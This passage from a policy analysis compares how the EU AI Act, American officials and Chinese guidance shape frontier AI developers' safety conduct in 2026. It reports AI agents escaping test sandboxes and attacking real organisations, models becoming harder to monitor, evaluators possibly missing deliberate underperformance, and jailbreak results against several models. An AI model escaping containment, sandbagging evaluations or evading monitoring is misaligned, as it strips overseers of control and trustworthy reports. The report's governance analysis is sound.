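Wen Yuheng said that Chinese regulators can measure companies against the Framework, but developers have to guess whether they will. EU law itself makes the Code a standard for assessing companies. This supports part of the case for guidance, since a text without legal force can shape behaviour when officials use it to judge compliance. It also suggests that binding law makes such a text more credible. A developer can opt out of the Code, as Meta did, but can avoid the Act only by leaving the European market.

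### What the Commission can do

The Act gives the Commission several powers of increasing severity. The table shows how many it had publicly used by 6 December 2026.

| Step | What it allows | Publicly used? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | Yes, since August |
| Evaluation | Test a model, or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code | No |
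| Formal investigation | Open proceedings over a suspected breach | No, but reportedly in preparation |
| Corrective measures | Require changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

Officials do not have to take the steps in strict order, but some have conditions. They can evaluate a model if the documents they received are not enough to judge compliance, or if they want to investigate a systemic risk. They can require measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

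The Commission's power to restrict a model resembles the control over market entry held by China's regulator, the CAC, and it could hurt a developer more than a fine. But a developer needs no approval to launch a model in the EU, so the Commission has to find a reason to intervene. The CAC can hold up a launch by not responding to a filing.

Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published in August 2026, reports that the Commission sends a second request before it penalises a developer for not responding.

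Even a modest fine is enough to make most companies answer a request for information. Suppose a full reply costs the invented company $1 million in staff time, and it expects any fine for refusing to be $150 million, a tenth of the maximum. It should answer if the chance of being fined exceeds 0.7%. A fine of the same size would justify the $100 million package of safety tests only if that chance exceeded 67%. The Act can therefore get information from companies well before it makes them pay for safety work they did not want to do.

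### Enforcement from August to December 2026

Published accounts disagree about when the Commission first used its powers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he was close to events, and his date fits Euractiv's 26 August report that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to October.

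The October date may reflect when the public learned the companies' names. In August Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would not say who had received requests. She named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview that the news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, reports that the Commission later sent both companies further questions about their incidents. The Commission most likely sent a general round of requests in late August and a second round to these two companies in the autumn.

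Reports also differ on what the first round covered. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about safety and then asked about copyright. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen that week, reports that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models and the copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Mätzler's account supports Euractiv's, because he says only providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Reuters story also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but the Act sets that ceiling for prohibited uses of AI.

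Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin relays.

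According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and self-improving AI. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about some of the same concerns. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

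These questions are much closer to catastrophic risk than what is known of the Chinese cases. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes, while the CAC reportedly investigated Moonshot over user data. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that several Chinese developers also received binding requests, but not whether these concerned safety or copyright.

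The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation into the two American companies when Euronews described it as investigating them in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's report makes a formal investigation look likely, but the Commission would still have to prove a breach.

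#### Can the AI Office keep up?

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 staff in the evaluation unit. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That may be enough staff to press a few leading companies hard, but probably not to check every new frontier model in depth. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism within the EU of the pace and resources of enforcement.

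A related problem is that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, as several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out in an open letter that Uuk summarises. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about the computing power used in training or the results of evaluations. They also want the Commission to go beyond requests and use evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

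Mätzler lists several ways the office now lets others report problems to it: a complaint tool, a whistleblower channel and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. Tips from employees may raise the chance of detection more cheaply than extra inspectors would, especially for models that a company uses only internally. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

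### Does the Act cover testing before release?

Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so the Commission may first have to show that the Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" that takes place before they go on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Developers can argue that the Act's exemption covers OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI was measuring what its models could do and at least one of them was unreleased. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawmakers probably would not have excluded laboratory experiments twice if they had wanted to regulate them. Legal experts argued for the exemption in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first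 enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

The experiment does not obviously count as testing in real-world conditions under the Act, even though the agents ended up attacking real companies. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI had meant to keep its models in a sandbox, and they escaped by accident.

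The Commission can make a better argument from Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The word "development" would add little if the duty started only at release. The two-week notification rule also suggests that duties begin before release, because a developer often knows that a model will pass the compute threshold before training ends. Under the Act's preamble, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation", although a preamble can only help to interpret the articles. Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers a model's entire lifecycle.

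Defenders of the exemption can accept most of this. They might say that a company that sells a model must show it dealt with the risks that arose during its development, but that this duty does not imply that the Act governs models the company never sells. On this reading, the Commission could examine OpenAI's tests after OpenAI releases the model involved, but might have no power over a model that stays inside the company.

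The exemption covers activity before a model reaches the market, so it gives little protection to tests of a model already on sale. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle starts with its main training run, and the developer's later work on the result counts as part of the same model. If an unreleased version came from the same run as a released one, the Commission could therefore argue that both are the same model, which is already on the market. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, which EU judges need not accept.

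Citing Bloomberg's sources, Stanciuc reports that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then focus on whether the company's safety procedures were adequate and treat the escape as evidence that they were not. This approach would fit a company such as OpenAI, which already sells frontier models in the EU and has promised in the Code to manage their risks. The Commission would find it much harder to act against a laboratory with no product on the European market.

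If the developers win, the Act will have a gap like the one in China's filing system, since both would apply only when a company offers something to the public. California's law explicitly covers internal use. The EU Act also excludes military uses, which AI Office director Lucilla Sioli has acknowledged, according to Agence Europe. A developer could in principle do some of its most dangerous work outside the Act's scope.

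The unresolved dispute already weakens deterrence, much as the threat of federal preemption does in California. An investigation that tested the question could therefore strengthen deterrence even if it ended in a small fine, but a defeat for the Commission would weaken it further.

### Binding duties can move

The EU has also weakened the Act by delaying some duties before companies had to comply with them. Many of the duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several, as Prabhakar and colleagues note. One of these duties requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it. Uuk reports that this duty now applies from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

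Because the duty did not yet apply on the original date, a company that had waited saved money compared with one that had prepared for that date. Repeated delays would lead companies to wait, and a binding rule that they expect lawmakers to postpone may prompt no more preparation than guidance does.

The revision did not itself delay the frontier duties. High-risk duties depend on what an AI system is used for and are in a different chapter from the duties for general-purpose models. The general-purpose duties had applied for a year by August 2026, when the Commission received its enforcement powers as planned. Lawmakers could still amend the frontier rules, but removing duties that companies already have, in a year when models had broken into outside organisations, would be politically harder than postponing duties that nobody yet has to meet.

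### What has changed in developers' conduct?

The year before the Commission's enforcement powers began gives a rough idea of what binding duties do without enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to use alerts from its scientific panel to watch developers during that year. Companies already had to publish a summary of their training data. Euractiv reports that many gave only sketchy information or none, and some did not answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright. The Commission sent formal requests within weeks of its powers taking effect. The law alone had evidently not been enough to make these companies comply, although training data is a sensitive subject and they may have taken their safety duties more seriously.

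Incident reporting provides the best evidence that the Act has directly affected safety. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, but California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the same breach there. The Code may partly explain the difference, because OpenAI had signed it and it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The Act defines serious incidents more narrowly and focuses on harm, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

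The notification probably changed less than this contrast suggests. OpenAI also announced its role in the breach publicly, so it would have had reason to inform a major regulator even without a legal duty. Regulatory bite would be clearer if a developer told the AI Office about an incident that no outsider had noticed. The Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, which suggests that it did not believe it had the full list. California's attorney general had a similar problem with OpenAI's public disclosures.

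The Act has probably also made developers document more. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office a safety framework and model reports, and the August requests forced companies to explain their practices to officials who can penalise false answers. As in California, however, several leading developers were already publishing such frameworks, so the existence of one is weak evidence of the Act's effect. Changes to the tests, staff or safeguards behind a framework would be better evidence, but outsiders mostly cannot see them.

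Outside evaluation has more room for improvement. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argued in April that outside evaluators typically use a model only through the customer interface and cannot examine its inner workings. It cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's model o3, in which METR warned that its methods might miss deliberate underperformance and that it had limited information for interpreting the results. METR did that work before the European duties applied, so it serves as a baseline. The Commission has since asked developers how much access they give, which puts pressure on them to offer more. If evaluators gain access to models' internal reasoning after these requests, the Act will probably be part of the reason.

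The Commission now depends less on developers' goodwill for access to their models. In the spring Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and Virkkunen said that from August such access would become mandatory where necessary. The change mainly affects companies that would have refused access, since they now face a possible fine.

Delayed or withheld launches would be the most visible sign of regulatory bite, but the known cases mostly have other causes. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from European users and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Act's duties for frontier models did not yet apply, and Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about using personal data for training. Virkkunen said in October 2026 that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but the Commission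 has not publicly used its power to keep a model off the market. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to two powerful models in June to comply with a US national security order.

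## Do Western governments also move developers without a binding rule?

In 2026 American officials got leading developers to take models offline, limit a release and reportedly stop a line of research, though no general rule required any of it. Informal leverage is therefore not unique to China, and it makes little sense to compare Chinese pressure with Western statutes alone.

### The case for threats

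In *Agency Threats*, the American law professor Tim Wu (2011) defends the use of warnings in place of rules. An agency can tell companies, for instance in a letter or a guidance document, that it will act if they continue a practice. Wu argues that such a threat can be a better choice than law when a technology is new and the facts are unclear, but is much harder to justify in a settled industry.

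Frontier AI meets Wu's conditions about as well as any industry could. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident did not cover the Hugging Face breach, but an official who relied on threats could have told OpenAI to report it anyway. Wu's argument also supports China's Framework, which officials can revise every year.

Brito (2014) objects that agencies often use informal methods to avoid review and other forms of accountability. An American agency that makes a rule normally has to publish a draft, consider comments and defend the result if somebody sues. It can make a threat without doing any of this. *Ruling by bullying*, an article on internet governance, adds that officials often make such threats in private, but accepts that the threats can still achieve regulatory goals.

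Review also affects regulatory bite. In the earlier model, a company has less reason to comply when officials are likely to punish compliant companies by mistake. Courts and published reasons help correct such mistakes, so a threat subject to neither may deter less than its size suggests.

### Four American cases

| Case | Who asked for what | Legal basis | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
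| Supply-chain designation, from February 2026 | The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions | None cited at first, then two procurement statutes | Refused and sued |
| Export-control letter, June 2026 | The Commerce Department required a licence before foreigners could use two Anthropic models | Export-control law, applied in a new way | Took both models offline, then agreed to security commitments |
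| Cryptography pause, autumn 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) wanted developers to stop AI-powered cryptography research | None publicly known | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly paused |
| Testing and audits, since 2024 | Federal officials wanted early access to models and outside audits | Voluntary agreements | Leading developers agreed |

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to reach an agreement, and it let the deadline pass.

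Shortly before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Both men gave these orders on social media. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) notes that neither cited a legal authority.

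The Pentagon followed with the legal paperwork in March, using two statutes, one covering defence contracts and one that can exclude a supplier from potentially all federal contracts. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers and judged that the designation went beyond what the law allows. Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) states that the company did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

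Anthropic had to sue in two courts because there were two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the other designation while the case continued.

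Both decisions were preliminary. The government appealed against the first, and the Washington court agreed that its own case needed a final decision quickly.

Going to court helped Anthropic even before the first judge ruled. Hegseth had announced a ban on all commercial activity between military contractors and the company. The government's lawyers then told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they added that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude as a tool to write software for a military system, though the Pentagon could still forbid that separately.

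In this case the government used its leverage against Anthropic's own limits on dangerous uses. Anthropic went to court instead of dropping them, so the pressure had no visible effect on those limits. It may have had more effect on other developers that sell to the military, since they have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that a lawyer arguing against the designation at a hearing in May said the Pentagon could just stop buying a model that did not meet its needs. The Pentagon went further and punished Anthropic after negotiations failed.

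### The letter that took two models offline

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to cooperate voluntarily with the government on releasing frontier models. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities.

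The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government presented the letter as legally binding rather than as a request. But it published neither the letter nor a rule from which other developers could learn what would prompt a similar letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes such private letters as fairly routine in the chip trade but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

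The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving customers remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Anthropic negotiated, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls after the company agreed to security commitments. Access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

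A 19-day freeze would cost the invented company from the earlier example about $540 million, at $200 million a week. Its $100 million of safety tests would therefore pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of such a freeze by more than about 18 percentage points. It is doubtful that they would, because Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, and Just Security could not tell why officials had singled out Anthropic. A developer that thinks officials choose their targets for political reasons will spend less on tests and more on good relations with Washington.

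Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

### The cryptography pause

While testing unreleased models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. The NSA, the main American agency for code-breaking and electronic spying, then asked developers to pause such research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November.

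The companies have not confirmed this. VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but finds it unclear whether every company complied. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which sounds more like an argument against a pause than for one.

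If Reuters' sources are right, this is a clear example of regulatory bite without a binding rule. The companies wanted to do the research, and their researchers were frustrated when it stopped. One source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

The companies may have complied out of fear, because the Commerce Department had shown in June how quickly it could take an AI model off the market. They may also have agreed with the NSA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make the decisions about research into code-breaking. In the theoretical model, agreement makes complying less burdensome, so a polite request may be enough.

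The NSA was also considering stricter measures, including requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limiting what commercial users can do, and giving the agency the first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Any clearance requirement could shut out the many foreign experts whom American developers employ.

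A rule or request can change what developers do without making anyone safer. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to fix them, so a long pause might leave the internet less secure. The NSA's case is that China could steal the results, a fear VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials.

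### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced in August 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release, though no statute required them to.

By June 2026, cooperation with the government could also affect who got a new model. Mayer Brown describes another developer that showed its next models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners. The developer called this a short-term step towards a wider release. It announced the limited release two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, so it had a recent example of what could happen without the government's goodwill.

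VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't name the models or his sources. Some of the models may be the ones that officials restricted in June, in which case the secret regime would be smaller than his account suggests.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord's status is uncertain, as the title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests. In December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each would hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline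 for technical controls. Minimum internal standards would follow by 31 January 2027.

The accord goes further on audits than SB 53, which does not require developers to hire an outside auditor. It is too early to say whether the pledge has bite. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

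Officials have begun to use the accord to judge companies' behaviour. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that during the alarm over cryptography in December, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that developers had to act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". Wen Yuheng expected Chinese regulators to use the Framework in much the same way.

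### Is there a European case?

No European government is publicly known to have made a frontier developer stop research or hold back a model without citing a rule. The nearest examples are milder. Anthropic offered access to Mythos, for instance, and both Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office.

Informal requests have also failed in Europe, including some of the Commission's early questions about copyright. European officials have less to bargain with, since most leading developers are based in the United States or China and do not depend on European governments for contracts or chips. Security services may have made requests that remain secret, as the NSA's did for months.

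### How American pressure differs from Chinese pressure

Access to courts is the clearest difference. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won a preliminary ruling in one court and got the government to narrow its threat. Alibaba, Ant and Didi did not publicly challenge their treatment in court. But American courts are less useful against a request such as the NSA's, because a judge may have no order to overturn. Even a company with a good case may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, because every week offline costs it money.

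The difference in publicity is smaller. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic in public, but the Commerce Department kept its letter secret, and the public learned of it from the company. Anonymous sources revealed both the NSA's request and the Chinese commerce ministry's meetings with developers. American companies and journalists can speak more freely than their Chinese counterparts, so outsiders probably see a larger share of the pressure in the United States. Counting known cases would therefore exaggerate how much American officials rely on such pressure compared with Chinese officials.

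American developers can also refuse government demands more easily than Chinese ones. They need no general approval to launch a model at home, while a Chinese company cannot launch a public chatbot without filing. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon and go on selling to other customers. No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused a comparable demand. Still, the June letter shows that American officials can create a barrier to the market within a day, using an untested legal theory.

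### Comparing like with like

American officials also have considerable discretion, which a contrast between Chinese discretion and Western statutes leaves out. The Framework is better compared with the White House accord, since neither has legal force but officials can hold companies to both. China's filing procedure is comparable to the Commerce Department's licence requirement, because each can keep a model from its users. SB 53 and the AI Act should be compared with China's binding rules, most of which concern content.

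This comparison makes China's advantage in informal pressure less certain. Chinese officials have more routine control over public services and face less resistance in court. But the public record of 2026 shows stronger American interventions on dangerous capabilities. The Commerce Department acted over a model's hacking abilities and the NSA acted over code-breaking, while the reported Chinese investigation of Moonshot was about user data.

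The American cases also make it harder to attribute developers' conduct to Western statutes. Two of the largest known changes in American developers' conduct in 2026, the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the reported halt in cryptography research, did not result from SB 53 or any other frontier safety law. Any estimate of such a law's effect must exclude what officials would have obtained without it. It must also account for government pressure against restraint, since the same government that asked for restraint in cryptography punished a developer for insisting on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons.

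## Do developers under binding law take more safety measures than those under guidance?

Western developers publish more about catastrophic risk than Chinese developers do, and Western models usually refuse dangerous requests more reliably. Binding law may explain only a small part of this gap, because much of the gap existed before the laws applied.

### Published frameworks

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The leading American developers all have one. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had none by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

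More than 20 Chinese companies have instead signed the industry alliance's commitments, which include a pledge to advance research on frontier safety, but they have not published details of how they are keeping them. Z.ai says it was the only Chinese company to sign the international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) cites a tracker that, as of the February 2025 deadline, had found no evidence that Z.ai had acted on any of the five main areas.

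### Published tests

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help people with little expertise through key stages of a biological threat. Anthropic ran the final rounds on the version it released, but it did not test for chemical risk.

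Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%), and only nine releases (1.1%) had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story.

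The companies may have tested these models privately, so the count measures disclosure and sets only a lower limit on testing. Few of the models can have been flagships, because nine companies released an average of 95 each in less than six years. The earliest models came out three years before the first version of the Framework.

But the record for recent Chinese flagship models is no better. In May 2026 Inferential Gap reviewed the latest technical documents from leading Chinese developers, including those for DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2.6 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0, and found no safety results in any of them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* had criticised the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 because the company did not appear to have tested the model's safety before release.

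There appears to be no comparable count of Western releases. A fair count would have to include minor and older models, and the share with published results would probably be much lower than the practice for Claude or GPT flagships suggests. Nobody can therefore use the 3.6% to calculate how much more Western developers disclose.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 compares both groups. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a company survey. The table gives the overall grades, with scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the grades in three of the areas.

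| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
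| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. The difference between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large, although both are American and operate under much the same laws. Those laws therefore leave developers a lot of room to do badly.

Mistral, a French company, came last although it had been subject to the AI Act since August 2025. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Mistral's grade is therefore evidence that a binding text is not enough by itself, but it cannot show the effect of enforcement.

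The grades partly measure how open a company is. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Institute's survey and took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the panel more information that can raise a company's grade.

Comparing each company's grades in different areas gives a better clue. The current harms area includes watermarking, user privacy and performance on standard safety benchmarks. All three Chinese companies did better there than on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside evaluation. Every American company except Anthropic did better on risk assessment.

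China has binding rules on labelling AI content and on personal data, but only guidance on dangerous capabilities. The Chinese grades fit the pattern we would expect if companies mainly do what binding rules require. A company's wealth or general competence cannot easily explain why it does well in one area and badly in another. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), reviewers also said that Chinese regulation gave companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators, citing binding rules on labelling and incident reporting among other things.

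The American evidence is weaker, because American developers were testing for dangerous capabilities before any law required it. SB 53 took effect between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, but American developers' grades did not rise much. Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's and xAI's fell, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's did not change. Of the Chinese companies, two fell and one stayed the same. The comparison is rough, partly because the Institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which may have lowered some American grades.

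The five American developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which is the clearest sign of the law's influence. The panel still found that some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. If the deadlines caused the updates, the law changed what the companies published, but that does not show that it changed how they build or release models.

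### What outside testers found

Third-party tests do not depend on what a company chooses to publish. In 2025, Concordia AI began regularly testing models from 15 developers around the world. In the third-quarter results, 40% of models scored above 80 for safeguards and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Google's models did not, although Google faces the same laws as OpenAI and Anthropic.

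The same tests measured honesty, because a model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions would be harder to control. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In an August update, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

Tests of individual Chinese models have found very weak safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) examined how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro resisted attempts to get help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism. Even attackers with little skill succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area.

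That summer, the nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive hacking tasks to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and also gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks with possible uses in weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Testers at Far.ai, also a nonprofit, discovered universal jailbreaks by the hundred when they examined Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, the same article reports. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different requests.

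Chinese models also differ greatly from one another. In late 2025, Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, tested how well models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards. Claude and MiniMax M2 both scored 100%, and GPT-4.5 scored 97%. DeepSeek scored 87%, Moonshot's Kimi K2 42% and one of Alibaba's models 32%, as TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports. MiniMax's result shows that a Chinese developer working under the same guidance as Moonshot can match the best Western safeguards, at least on a vendor's test of harmful answers.

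Chinese state bodies also test models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as controllable risk. CAICT later found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Most of CAICT's reported results do not identify the models, according to *ChinAI #351*. Developers may learn their own results, but customers and journalists cannot use anonymous scores to pressure a particular company.

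### Exceptions in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, has worked with Concordia AI on a framework that resembles the Western ones. It divides models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green-zone model normally while monitoring it, but a yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk.

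Among commercial developers, Z.ai has gone furthest. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Z.ai first offered the model through its own services, with a filter and a monitor to catch harmful hacking, and arranged for selected security partners to test it. Inferential Gap believes this was the first time a Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. Moonshot had held back Kimi K3's weights for 11 days, but apparently for technical reasons.

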